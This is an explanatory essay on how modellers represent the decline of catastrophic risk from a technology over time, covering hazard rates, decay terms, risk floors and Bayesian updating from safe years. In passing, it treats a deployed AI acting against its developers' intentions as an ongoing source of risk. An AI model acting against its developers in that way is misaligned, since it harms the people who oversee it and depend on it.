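# Whether catastrophic risk from a technology should decay after society adapts

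## What it means for a technology's risk to decay

Some technologies carry a small yearly chance of existential catastrophe for as long as people have them. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Nuclear weapons are the oldest case, and engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are newer ones. Anyone who models such a danger over centuries has to decide how the yearly chance changes, if at all, after the technology arrives. For example, if a technology arrives with a 0.2% chance of catastrophe a year and the model runs for 1,000 years, the modeller has to decide whether to keep the chance at 0.2% throughout.

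If the yearly chance of catastrophe never falls, a catastrophe eventually becomes more likely than not. But people usually build defences, write rules and learn from near misses, so the yearly chance may fall. The part of a model that represents this fall is the *decay term*, or damping term. It takes one line to write but combines several separate claims about the world.

### The basic quantities

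The *hazard rate* is the chance per year that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. In the example it is 0.2%, or 0.002. With a constant hazard of 0.2%, the chance as seen from year zero that the catastrophe strikes in year 600 is only about 0.06%, because in most possible histories it has already struck by then. That chance shrinks with every later year, although nobody has become any safer. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, an internal paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, therefore distinguishes the hazard rate from the density of deaths, which must fall as survivors become few even if the hazard rate stays constant.

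*Cumulative hazard* is the hazard rate added up over a period. At a rate of 0.002 a year, it is 0.2 over a century and 2 over 1,000 years. Because it can exceed 1, it is not itself a probability, but a cumulative hazard H converts into a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). For example, the economist Li Gan, in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), takes a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year, which adds up to 0.12 and gives a probability of about 11%.

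The *survival probability* is e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard. After a century at 0.2% a year, it is about 82%. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) plots the hazard rate over time, so that the cumulative hazard is the area under the curve. Humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if that area is finite, which requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero quickly enough.

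*State risk* builds up with every year spent at a given level of technology. *Transition risk*, which some writers call step risk, comes from moving to a new level of technology and does not depend on how long people stay there. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, traces the distinction to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and uses asteroids as an example of state risk. A collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029 because there is one more year in which it can happen.

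Nuclear weapons have posed both state and transition risks. An arsenal on alert is a state risk because each year adds some chance of war. The first test explosion carried a transition risk, which ended when the test was over. Shovelain and Turchin (2018) recall in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe* that scientists had estimated the chance that the explosion would set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere.

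A decay term therefore belongs mainly to state risk, but the distinction between state and transition risk is less sharp than the definitions suggest. A hazard that starts high and dies away within months looks just like a transition risk on a chart that covers a millennium. One technology can also carry both kinds of risk for a long time. In the continually advancing AI that Gan considers, a model already in use can act against its developers' intentions in any month (state risk), while training each stronger model is a new step with unknown consequences (transition risk).

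### The general form

Write h(t) for the hazard rate t years after the technology arrives. The form used from here on has four parameters:

h(t) = h₀, while t is less than L

h(t) = h∞ + (h₀ − h∞) · e^(−λ(t − L)), from year L onwards

The hazard stays at its starting level h₀ during an *adaptation lag* of L years. After that, the part of the hazard above its *floor* h∞ shrinks at a rate of λ (lambda) per year. This part halves every 0.693/λ years, which is the hazard's *half-life*.

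In an invented example, h₀ is 0.2%, the lag is 30 years, the half-life is 50 years and the floor is 0.01%. The hazard stays at 0.2% through year 30, then falls to 0.105% by year 80 and about 0.058% by year 130. Long before year 1,000, its difference from the floor is negligible. If λ is zero, the formula reduces to the constant hazard.

**h₀** is the level of danger from the technology before protection begins to work. It is usually the number of groups with access multiplied by the chance that each causes a catastrophe in a given year. Shovelain and Turchin start with a fixed set of groups, for instance 100 that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance a year, which comes to about 0.1% a year in all. Holding h₀ flat during the lag therefore assumes that neither the number of groups nor the danger from each one grows in that time. Shovelain and Turchin think that both grow exponentially, so on their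 view even the flat stretch at the start of the curve understates the risk.

The lag **L** is the time people need to notice the danger, work out a response and put it in place. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that adaptation can anticipate a harm as well as react to it. A society that prepared before the technology arrived could have a lag of zero.

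A modeller who chooses a constant λ sets how fast the risk falls, and also assumes that every half-life removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, so the tenth halving takes no longer than the first. This is a strong assumption, because the obvious fixes usually come early.

The curve can also describe a sudden improvement whose timing is uncertain. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economics paper on how fast to scale up risky technologies, a technology can switch from "bad" to "good" at some rate, for example if researchers find a vaccine. In any single history the hazard then drops all at once, but averaged over many possible histories it follows the same exponential curve, at least while catastrophes are too rare to affect the average much. The switching rate can also be lower when the technology is used on a larger scale, because large-scale harms are harder to mitigate.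 In that case, λ depends partly on how fast people roll the technology out.

The floor **h∞** is the hazard that no amount of adaptation removes. Setting it to zero assumes that the technology will eventually become perfectly safe. Past experience is much weaker evidence about h∞ than about λ. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) grants that aviation, nuclear energy and medicine all developed standards and institutions for managing their hazards, and concludes that these histories show improvement is possible but don't settle whether the safeguards will be adequate. In the notation here, they are evidence that λ is above zero, but they don't show where the curve flattens out.

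The formula makes risk decline with calendar time, but in several models of AI risk the decline depends on safety work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) measures safety knowledge by how much it reduces the hazard, so adding 0.693 units to the stock halves the hazard at every later date. Without safety research, the hazard in this model does not decay.

A model can also imply a pattern of decay without containing a decay term. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if AI development runs unpaced up to systems that dominate the top human experts. It counts no hazard after that point, which amounts to an immediate drop to a floor of zero. As the paper makes explicit, the danger ends on completion, perhaps because an AI of that ability, if still under control, can help align its successors.

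### Four different things that can fall

"The risk has gone down" can mean at least four things, and a decay term in the form above expresses only one of them, which is that **the hazard of one technology falls**. For example, engineered pathogens might remain as easy to make as before, but early detection and fast vaccines make it less likely in any year that one of them ends civilisation.

**The total risk from all technologies** can fail to fall even if the risk from each one decays. Suppose that a new technology with a hazard of 0.2% arrives every 50 years, and that each hazard decays towards zero with a half-life of 50 years. The total eventually settles into a cycle, jumping to about 0.4% at each arrival and falling to about 0.2% before the next. Shovelain and Turchin count around ten main types of hypothetical existential risk and expect the list to lengthen. Trammell and Aschenbrenner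 work with the total directly. Their hazard rate is for a whole state of technology, which may include both a widespread ability to engineer pathogens and the means to detect and quarantine new diseases, so what matters is whether the next developments raise or lower the hazard on balance. The debate over the "time of perils", a limited period of high risk followed by lasting safety if humanity survives it, is also about this total.

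Risk can also appear to decay because **the estimate of the hazard falls**, even if the hazard itself has not changed. *The Precipice revisited* (Ord, 2024), the philosopher Toby Ord's review of how the largest risks have changed since his book *The Precipice*, reports that progress in controlling carbon emissions is lowering the risk from climate change, and that a better understanding of how strongly the climate responds to carbon is reducing the chances of extreme warming. Both would look the same in a table of risk estimates, but only the lower emissions change what will happen to the planet, since learning more about the climate's sensitivity does not alter it. Ord also judges that the risk of nuclear war has risen, so a technology's hazard can increase again decades after its arrival, which the formula above does not allow.

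Finally, **the damage per event can fall while events come as often as before.** Whether this counts as decay depends on which event the hazard rate refers to. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* calculates its simplest hazard by multiplying the rate of disasters by the probability that a disaster kills everyone. With one disaster a century and a one in five chance that it kills everyone, the hazard of extinction is 0.2% a year. If food reserves and scattered refuges reduce that chance to one in ten, the hazard halves to 0.1%, but a count of disasters would show no change. Conversely, a fall in the number of accidents is weak evidence that the hazard of extinction has fallen if only the small ones have stopped.

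### Adaptation and abandonment

A hazard rate also falls when people give up the technology, which can look the same as adaptation on a graph. Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as lowering the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread, and distinguish it from measures that change which capabilities exist or who can get them. They sort adaptive measures by where they break the chain from use to harm. If criminals use AI to help them send deceptive emails, making staff contact details hard to find is *avoidance*, training staff so that the emails fail is *defence*, and limiting the harm after a break-in, for example by having planted false documents among the real ones, is *remedy*.

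Their two historical examples show how hard it can be to distinguish adapting to a technology from giving it up. British pedestrian deaths fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns. That is adaptation in the sense meant here, because cars remained in use while protections increased. The number of British smokers also fell. Cigarettes remained on sale, so this example fits a definition that holds availability fixed, but the change was largely that people stopped using the product.

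Economic models combine restricting a technology with protecting against it more often than they separate the two. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture at the University of Tasmania, makes extinction risk depend on a stock of dangerous capability and a stock of defensive capacity, so a government can restrain the capability or build up the defence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a single policy variable, which covers both bans on risky production processes and spending on pandemic detection. The hazard in their model can therefore fall because society has learned to handle a technology or because it has stopped using it. If a government lifts a ban and nobody has built any protection in the meantime, the hazard goes back to h₀. Protection such as vaccines and trained inspectors remains after a law changes, although it can wear out.

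In Gan's model, pausing AI development removes the danger of the next step for as long as the pause lasts, but the systems already in use keep adding state risk every month.

### Who needs an answer

People who estimate humanity's chances beyond the period their evidence covers need an assumption about how risk changes over time. The Treasury lecture cites Ord's figure of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century. That figure does not determine the risk in the following century, and a forecaster who reuses it there is assuming a constant hazard, deliberately or not.

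In deciding whether to speed up or delay research, the cause of the decay matters as much as its speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's hazard at about 0.1% a year, after a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern, and let it fall eventually as a richer society spends more on safety. A sudden ten-year leap in technology then raises the probability of long-run survival from about 65% by roughly 0.7 percentage points, because humanity skips ten dangerous years. When safety comes from progress in this way, delay prolongs the danger. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero. But the 2024 version also includes a case in which protection improves over time, however fast technology advances. In that case, a large enough acceleration reduces a positive probability of survival to zero, while delay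 lets protection catch up.

Whether risk decays also affects how to compare ways of spending on safety. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends an earlier model by Ord and others to examine how the value of reducing risk changes with the structure of the risk and with how long a reduction persists. The invented numbers from earlier show why structure matters. With a half-life of 50 years and a low floor, most of the hazard that a safety programme could remove lies in the first 150 years, so a programme that starts in year 300 can remove little. If the hazard stays at 0.2%, a programme can remove as much in year 900 as in year 1.

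## How a decay term changes the total risk

The survival probability is e^(−H) because the chances of surviving each year multiply. With a hazard of 0.2% a year, the chance of lasting 100 years is 0.998^100, or 81.86%. Adding the hazards first gives H = 0.2 and nearly the same answer, e^(−0.2) or 81.87%, because 1 − h is very close to e^(−h) when the yearly hazard h is small.

The small gap disappears if the hazard acts continuously rather than once a year. Let S(t) be the probability of surviving to year t. Over a short interval dt it drops by h(t) · S(t) · dt, which is the hazard multiplied by the chance that anyone is still there to face it. The function that falls in this way is

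S(t) = e^(−H(t))

where H(t) is the cumulative hazard up to year t. A decay term changes the chance of survival only by changing H(t).

### A hazard that never falls

If the hazard stays at 0.2%, H grows by 0.002 every year without limit. The chance of catastrophe is 18% in 100 years, passes 50% in year 347 and reaches 86% by year 1,000. By year 10,000 the chance of survival is about 1 in 485 million. With any constant yearly chance of survival below 1, the chance of surviving for ever is exactly zero. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, starts from this result and works out what anything from the data on a hard drive to a civilisation would need to last indefinitely.

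Under a constant hazard, a survivor's expected future lifetime is the same however long it has already lasted (Sandberg, *Survivorship curves and existential risk*). With a hazard of 0.2% a year, that lifetime is always 500 years.

A constant hazard fits the fossil record of other species fairly well. Sandberg cites the biologist Leigh Van Valen's finding that extinction rates stay roughly constant within families of organisms. Some data depart slightly from this pattern, in both directions. In foraminifera, a group of marine microorganisms, the chance of extinction rises from 0.08 per million years for a species one million years old to 0.17 for one 40 million years old, while other data on marine plankton suggest a slight slowing. So there is little precedent in nature for a hazard that fades away. But the fossil record is a weak guide here because, unlike humans, these species don't study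 what might kill them and take precautions.

### A hazard that halves every 50 years

If the same 0.2% annual hazard decays towards zero with a half-life of 50 years, the first 50 years add 0.072 to the cumulative hazard, and each later 50-year period adds half as much as the one before. The total is 0.144, twice the first period's contribution. In general, the total is h₀/λ, the initial hazard divided by the decay rate. Here λ is 0.693/50, or 0.01386, which gives 0.002/0.01386 = 0.144. The chance of catastrophe over all time is then 13%, and nearly all of that falls in the first three centuries.

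Eubanks expresses the total risk in "years at risk", the number of years at the starting hazard that would be as dangerous as the whole infinite future. With exponential decay at rate λ, this is 1/λ, or 1.44 half-lives. In the example, an endless future with decay is as dangerous as 72 years at the starting hazard.

His hard-drive example shows how little effort this can take in a favourable case. Suppose each drive has a 50% chance of failing each year, failures are independent, and the owner replaces failed drives and adds one more copy of the data each year. The chance of losing every copy is 1/2 in the first year, 1/4 in the second and 1/8 in the third. The data then have a 29% chance of lasting for ever, the same as their chance of surviving 1.79 years at a constant 50% annual risk.

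If protection starts to work only after a lag, the hazard stays at its full level during the lag. A lag of thirty years at 0.2% a year adds 0.06 to the total, which becomes 0.204, or 102 years at risk. The chance of catastrophe for all time rises from 13% to about 18%, roughly the same as the risk over a single century at a constant hazard.

A floor changes the result completely. With all four parameters, the cumulative hazard at any time t after the lag is

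H(t) = h₀ · L + ((h₀ − h∞)/λ) · (1 − e^(−λ(t − L))) + h∞ · (t − L)

The first term is the risk from the lag. The second is the risk from the part of the hazard that decays, and it soon levels off. But the third term keeps growing if h∞ is above zero, so the chance of survival again goes to zero. With no lag and a floor of 0.01% a year, the chance of catastrophe is 21% in 1,000 years and 68% in 10,000, and it passes one half around year 5,560. Compared with the constant hazard, the decay term delays the point at which catastrophe becomes more likely than not by about 5,200 years. Over a million years with the same floor, the chance of survival is less than 1 in 10⁴³.

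Extra copies don't help against a risk that stays above some fixed level if it strikes all of them together. In Eubanks's example, a giant comet with a fixed yearly chance of destroying every drive brings the data's chance of lasting forever back to zero. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, reach the same conclusion about any shared risk that doesn't fall towards zero, and they expect shared risks to be the main threat in practice once there are enough copies. Humanity can therefore survive indefinitely only if every such shared risk can be made to keep falling towards zero.

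### How fast is fast enough

Catastrophe is still eventually certain if the hazard falls toward zero too slowly. The borderline is a hazard that falls in proportion to 1/t.

If the hazard in the example is 0.002/(1 + t/50), it still reaches half its starting level in year 50, but the second halving takes 100 years, the third takes 200, and each later one takes twice as long as the one before. Each halving period has half the hazard of the previous one but lasts twice as long, so each adds the same amount to the cumulative hazard, about 0.07. Because the halvings never end, the total grows without limit.

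Although catastrophe is mathematically certain eventually, that can matter very little over any period people plan for, because the chance grows extremely slowly. It passes one half after ten of these periods, around year 51,000, and takes about 500 billion years to reach 90%.

Sandberg and Armstrong state that if the hazard is proportional to t^(−α), the total hazard is bounded when α is above 1 and unbounded when α is exactly 1. It is also unbounded when α is below 1, because the hazard then falls more slowly. Even a bounded total can be high, and Eubanks shows that the number of years at risk grows without limit as α approaches 1 from above. With α = 1.1 and the hazard again first halving in year 50, the example has 570 years at risk and a 68% chance of catastrophe over all time.

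By year 10,000, that curve gives a 37% chance of catastrophe and the 1/t curve gives 41%. Nobody could collect a record long enough to tell them apart, although the 1/t curve eventually makes catastrophe certain and the other leaves a 32% chance of surviving forever. For a modeller, it matters more that both figures are far above the 13% that exponential decay gives. All three hazards halve in the first 50 years, but only the exponential one keeps halving every 50 years, so it is the optimistic choice if the obvious fixes come early.

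Sandberg's survivorship paper models disasters whose death tolls follow a power law, so large ones are rarer than small ones. If the population grows exponentially, the chance that a disaster is large enough to kill everyone falls exponentially. This result doesn't hold if disasters grow along with the population, as they might if the same networks that feed more people also carry diseases to all of them.

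Slower growth in protection gives a slower decline in risk. Sandberg and Armstrong find that the number of backup copies need only grow with the logarithm of time to leave a chance of indefinite survival. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 10 chance of being destroyed each year. If the owner adds a copy each time the elapsed years grow tenfold, the yearly chance of losing them all falls roughly as 1/t, and the copies are certain to be lost eventually. Adding a copy each time the years grow ninefold is just enough to leave some chance of surviving forever.

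### Which assumption matters at which horizon

The table gives the chance of catastrophe in the example. Every row starts from the same hazard of 0.2% a year.

| Course of the hazard | 30 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | All time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 6% | 18% | 86% | over 99.99% | 100% |
| Half-life 50 years, no floor | 5% | 10% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| 30-year lag, then half-life 50 years, no floor | 6% | 14% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
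| Half-life 50 years, floor 0.01% | 5% | 11% | 21% | 68% | 100% |
| 30-year lag, then half-life 50 years, floor 0.01% | 6% | 14% | 25% | 70% | 100% |
| Falling as 1/t, halved by year 50 | 5% | 10% | 26% | 41% | 100% |

Over 30 years, the decay term changes the total risk by about one percentage point, so a government planning for the next few decades can leave it out. Over a century, a constant hazard gives almost twice the total risk of one that starts to decay immediately, and over 1,000 years it gives more than six times as much.

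"Decades" here means "less than a half-life". If people learned to handle a technology so quickly that the hazard halved every five years, the risk over 30 years would be 1.4% instead of 6%, and the decay term would matter a lot even to a short-term planner. A very long half-life does little to reduce the total risk. If the hazard halved every 500 years with no floor, the chance of a catastrophe ever happening would still be 76%.

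The starting hazard and the lag determine most of the early risk. In the row with an immediate start and a floor of 0.01%, halving the starting hazard cuts the 30-year risk from about 4.8% to 2.5%, while cutting the floor to a tenth of its level changes the risk by less than 0.05 percentage points. Over 10,000 years, the floor matters more. Halving the starting hazard lowers the risk only from 68% to 66%, whereas cutting the floor to 0.001% lowers it to 22%. From about year 1,370 onwards, the floor's contribution to the cumulative hazard exceeds the total that the decaying part will ever contribute.

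This is a problem for claims about the far future, because the floor becomes visible only once the decaying part is small, which takes several centuries in the example.

Early action also reduces the total risk more than the same action taken later. Sandberg's survivorship paper plots survival on a logarithmic scale, where a constant hazard is a straight line sloping downwards and a lower hazard makes the slope gentler. The earlier the slope becomes gentler, the more people are alive at any later date. In the example without a floor, each year taken off the lag lowers the all-time chance of catastrophe by about a sixth of a percentage point. Only a further cut to the remaining hazard can make up for a year at the full hazard.

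These figures are all for one technology with a known starting hazard. New technologies would add their own curves, raising the total risk. But a commenter on a forum post by Ismam about risk modelling points out that ignoring uncertainty about the hazard overstates how fast risk compounds.

### A floor with evidence behind it

Natural hazards are the only part of the risk floor with a long record. Asteroids and supervolcanoes would still threaten humanity even if every technology became perfectly safe. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimate how large this risk could be using only the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years.

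Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors use the survival formula in reverse, working from how long humans have survived to a limit on the natural hazard. If that hazard is μ per year, the probability of lasting 200,000 years is e^(−200,000μ). This is less than one in a million at a hazard of 1 in 14,000 a year, and one in ten at 1 in 87,000. They conclude that the yearly chance of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. If the right record to use is that of the genus *Homo*, which goes back about two million years, the second figure becomes 1 in 870,000.

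One objection is that only survivors can look back, so they will always find a record of survival, whatever the risk was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues model this by supposing that a species must reach a further stage, such as language or science, before it can ask about its past risk. If that stage can arrive at any time with a constant probability, correcting for this effect loosens the bounds on the risk by less than a factor of two. This is because, under a high hazard, the few species that reached science would mostly have reached it quickly, and would see a short record of survival. The record becomes uninformative only if science needs a nearly fixed amount of time, close to 200,000 years. The researchers find this implausible, citing art and advanced tools in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

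They also check the bounds against other evidence. Typical extinction rates for mammals and estimated rates of large asteroid impacts are both lower than the bounds. One estimate puts eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres at about one every 17,000 years, which may exceed the bounds, but communities in South Africa thrived through the largest eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago.

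The floor of 0.01% in the example is 1 in 10,000, which is above even the most cautious of these bounds. A modeller who chooses it is therefore assuming that some man-made danger will never go away, and needs a reason for that assumption. If the technology's hazard instead decays to zero and only natural risk remains, the chance of catastrophe in 10,000 years is at most 57% if natural risk is 1 in 14,000, 23% if it is 1 in 87,000, and 14% if it is 1 in 870,000.

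Even natural risk may not be permanent. The forum entry *Time of perils* quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who thinks that wealth and technology will make people immune to natural disasters and that the rate of existential catastrophe will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. On that view, risk has almost no floor. The fossil record can't be used to test this, because it covers only people without such technology.

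The record also does not limit the starting hazard of anything new. The bounds hold only for risks that have stayed constant or declined over human history, so they don't cover nuclear weapons, which are too recent. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite John F. Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even. Even if only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the chance of extinction that year would have been more than four times their most cautious bound.

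### When the choice of curve outweighs the evidence

In the invented example, one starting hazard gives a total risk of between 13% and 86% over 1,000 years. A model fitted to real forecasts can show a similar spread. Alfredo Sepulveda-Jimenez (2026) asks how likely human civilisation is to suffer an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years, and compares three structures for the hazard. The first is a time of perils. The second is a Markov chain in which civilisation moves at random between states, each with its own risks, and collapse results from whichever of several causes occurs first. In the third, the hazard depends on how technology's capabilities and the quality of its governance develop.

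Sepulveda-Jimenez treats the natural background rate as the only quantity that can be identified from data, and ties it to the bound from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. The other quantities come from prior assumptions and from forecasts of extinction by 2100 made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The resulting median probabilities of collapse within 1,000 years range from about 0.01 to 0.49. This spread is wider than the uncertainty within any one model, and he attributes it almost entirely to the choice of model structure. He concludes that a single figure for risk over such a long period mostly reflects the structure its author assumed.

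The exact range deserves some caution. The paper's listing on a research aggregator includes no journal name or mention of peer review. The lowest median is also labeled "post-alignment", which suggests it assumes people have already solved the problem of making AI systems pursue their developers' intended goals. If so, part of the gap between 0.01 and 0.49 reflects the difference between a fortunate future and an average one, and would remain even if everyone agreed on the shape of the curve.

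The general conclusion doesn't depend on those details, because a forecast for 2100 covers only the period in which different hazard curves give nearly the same total risk. Suppose forecasters agree on a 10% chance of catastrophe over the next 75 years. A constant hazard of 0.14% a year fits that forecast, and so does a hazard that starts at 0.23% a year and halves every 50 years. Over 1,000 years, however, the constant hazard gives a 75% chance of catastrophe and the decaying one gives 15%. Better forecasts of the total risk by 2100 would not help us choose between them.

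## When the estimate falls but the danger does not

A sensible estimate of a technology's hazard falls with every safe year, even if the hazard is constant and nobody has adapted to anything. This happens because nobody knew at the start how large the hazard was, and a long safe record is unlikely if the hazard is high. So living with a dangerous technology for 80 years, about as long as nuclear weapons have existed, does not by itself show that people have made it safer.

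Suppose a technology's hazard is either 0.39% or 0.01% a year, with equal probability, so that the average is 0.2%. The chance of 80 safe years is 73% if the higher figure is right and 99% if the lower one is. After 80 safe years, the probability that the lower figure is right therefore rises to 58%, and the expected hazard falls to 0.17%. After 1,000 safe years, the expected hazard is 0.02%, although the technology's actual hazard has not changed since it arrived.

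### Learning from safe years

Usually the hazard could lie anywhere in a range. A common way to describe such uncertainty is a gamma distribution, which has a shape a and a rate b and gives each possible hazard μ a probability density proportional to

μ^(a − 1) · e^(−bμ)

The average of this distribution is a/b. If the true hazard is μ, the chance of t safe years is e^(−μt). By Bayes' rule, the density after t safe years is proportional to the product of the two expressions:

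μ^(a − 1) · e^(−(b + t)μ)

This is another gamma distribution with the same shape, a, and a rate of b + t, so the expected hazard is now a/(b + t). The starting distribution, or prior, works like an earlier record of b years in which catastrophes happened a times, and each safe year makes that record longer.

With a = 0.5 and b = 250, the expected hazard starts at 0.2% a year. The prior is lopsided, with half its probability below 0.09% and a tenth above 0.54%. After 80 safe years, the expected hazard falls to 0.5/330, or 0.15%.

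The chance of surviving t years, averaged over the prior, is (b/(b + t))^a. For 1,000 years this is the square root of 250/1,250, or 45%, so the chance of catastrophe is about 55%. With a known constant hazard of 0.2% a year, it is 86%. Both calculations start from the same average hazard, but uncertainty lowers the long-run risk because some of the possible hazards are so low that a technology can go many centuries without a catastrophe.

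The size of this effect depends on how unsure the forecaster was initially. A narrower prior with a = 5 and b = 2,500 has the same average but behaves almost like a known hazard.

| Constant hazard averaging 0.2% | Expected hazard after 80 safe years | Catastrophe within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 0.20% | 18% | 86% | over 99.99% |
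| Narrow prior (a = 5, b = 2,500) | 0.19% | 18% | 81% | 99.97% |
| Wide prior (a = 0.5, b = 250) | 0.15% | 15% | 55% | 84% |

A forecaster can't avoid this choice by relying on the record alone. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* criticises astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's rule for predicting how long something will last purely from its age. The rule sets the hazard at 1 divided by the age, which is the formula above with a = 1 and b = 0. For an 80-year-old technology it gives 1.25% a year, eight times the figure from the wide prior. The paper objects that most things have their own time scales, which belong in the prior. The human death rate, for example, stays low for decades and then rises rapidly. A technology's hazard could rise in a similar way if the technology became cheap enough for many more groups to use, and the safe decades would then be a poor guide to the later ones.

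The gamma distribution is convenient and has some theoretical support. *Shifting attention to old age* (2019), a paper on death rates among the very old, cites a proof by Abbring and van den Berg that, in a large class of models, the mix of hazards among survivors approaches a gamma distribution over time.

### Why survival still tends to zero

The expected hazard a/(b + t) is a form of the 1/t curve, which falls too slowly for anyone to survive forever. With the wide prior, the chance of survival is 16% after 10,000 years and 1.6% after a million. The million-year figure is still far higher than it would be under a known floor of 0.01% a year.

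The chance of survival levels off above zero only if the prior gives positive probability to a hazard that is exactly zero, or to one that falls towards zero fast enough. The gamma distribution gives no probability to a hazard of exactly zero, however much it gives to very small hazards. If a forecaster assigns a 10% probability to a hazard of zero and spreads the other 90% over the wide prior, the chance of survival falls towards 10% rather than zero.

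The *expected* length of the future is even more sensitive to the lowest hazards. It is 500 years with a known hazard of 0.2%, 625 years with the narrow prior, and infinite with the wide prior. Catastrophe is still certain to come eventually under the wide prior, but the expectation is infinite because the chance of survival falls so slowly that its sum over all future years is infinite. A few decades of safety can't show whether the prior has the right shape near zero, so an infinite expectation like this comes mostly from the formula.

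Economists use the same mathematics in discounting, the practice of giving future benefits less weight than present ones. A benefit t years away, discounted at a yearly rate r, is worth e^(−rt) of its face value today. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) argues that when the future rate is unknown, we should average the discount factors, e^(−rt), rather than the rates. At long horizons, the factors from high rates are close to zero, so nearly all of the average comes from the lowest rate. The single rate that would give the same average therefore falls towards the lowest possible rate as t grows.

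If the hazard replaces the discount rate, the discount factor becomes the probability of survival. In the example with two possible hazards, 0.39% and 0.01% a year, the lower one accounts for 98% of the chance of surviving 1,000 years. Averaging factors instead of rates is less controversial here than in economics, because the overall chance of survival is the average of the chances under each hazard.

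Two of Weitzman's qualifications matter for catastrophic risk. First, high rates that are certain to apply in the near future still count in full. If the hazard stays at 0.2% a year for 300 years before any safer state is possible, humanity has a 45% chance of never reaching it. Second, low rates might last a very long time but not forever, in which case the result holds for distant centuries but fails over longer periods.

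In a forum comment, Shulman applies Weitzman's result to the lifetime of civilisation. A reader later reposted the comment in a discussion of David Thorstad's argument about the value of reducing existential risk. Shulman thinks civilisation is more than 50% likely to reach a lasting safe state, with protections such as cheap detection of pathogens, settlements in space and treaties enforced by AI systems. He argues that this probability is enough to make civilisation's life expectancy very long, and that anyone who disagrees needs to be well over 99% confident that civilisation will never reach such a state.

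The arithmetic supports Shulman. If there is an even chance of a safe state that lasts a billion years, the expected future is about 500 million years, however early the end comes otherwise. A 1% chance still gives 10 million years. But the even chance of an early end remains, and the long expectation depends on how likely we think the safe state is, about which past survival is weak evidence. Someone who began with even odds between an annual hazard of zero and one of 0.2% would be only 54% confident of zero after 80 safe years. Shulman's case rests on what future technology and institutions could do, so it depends on society actually adapting, as well as on Weitzman's mathematics.

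### Counting the same evidence twice

A falling estimate and a falling hazard can produce exactly the same survival curve. *Mortgage Burnout and Selection Effects in Heterogeneous Cox Hazard Models* (2026) proves this for a pool of home loans. The quickest borrowers to refinance leave first, so the pool's refinancing rate drops even if no borrower changes. If the borrowers' tendencies to refinance follow a gamma distribution, the pool is statistically indistinguishable from one in which all borrowers share the same tendency, which declines as 1/t.

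Unemployment researchers face the same problem. People who have been out of work for longer are less likely to find a job in the next week, either because being unemployed for a long time harms their chances or because the most employable people have already found jobs. *Duration Dependence and Heterogeneity* (2023) shows that job-finding rates alone can't separate these explanations, and uses differences in how much notice workers had of their layoffs to do so.

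Humanity has only one history. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) points out that, for a single process, it isn't really possible to tell an unknown fixed rate from one that responds to past events. A forecaster who only wants the chance of survival can use the curve without knowing which explanation is true, but someone deciding whether existing protections work needs to know.

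A modeller can mistakenly use one safe record as evidence for both explanations. Suppose the estimated hazard has fallen from 0.2% to 0.15% over 80 safe years, exactly as the wide prior predicts. The updating formula already accounts for the whole fall, and will lower the estimate further if more safe years follow. A modeller might also attribute the fall to adaptation, with a half-life of about 200 years, and apply that decay to all later years. The formula alone gives a 50% chance of catastrophe in the next 1,000 years. Multiplying the formula's expected hazard by the extra decay term cuts this to about 24%, with no new evidence.

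The same mistake is harder to see when the starting figure comes from experts. An expert who puts the yearly risk from nuclear weapons at 0.2% today has presumably already considered the decades without a nuclear war. A model that then lowers the figure because of those decades counts the same evidence twice.

A forecast can include both updating and adaptation if there is separate evidence for the adaptation term. The two still interact, because safe years are weaker evidence about the original danger when protection is good. The general formula, given in *Analysis of Unobserved Heterogeneity via Accelerated Failure Time Models* (2017), adds accumulated exposure to b instead of calendar time. If protection has halved the hazard every 50 years, 80 calendar years are equivalent to 48 years at the original level. The estimate of the original hazard then falls to 0.17% instead of 0.15%, and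 today's hazard, after protection, is about 0.055%.

### Whether survivors can learn from survival

All of this assumes that survival is evidence of low risk. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this evidence is much weaker than it looks when the danger is extinction, because no one would be left to observe the cases where it happened.

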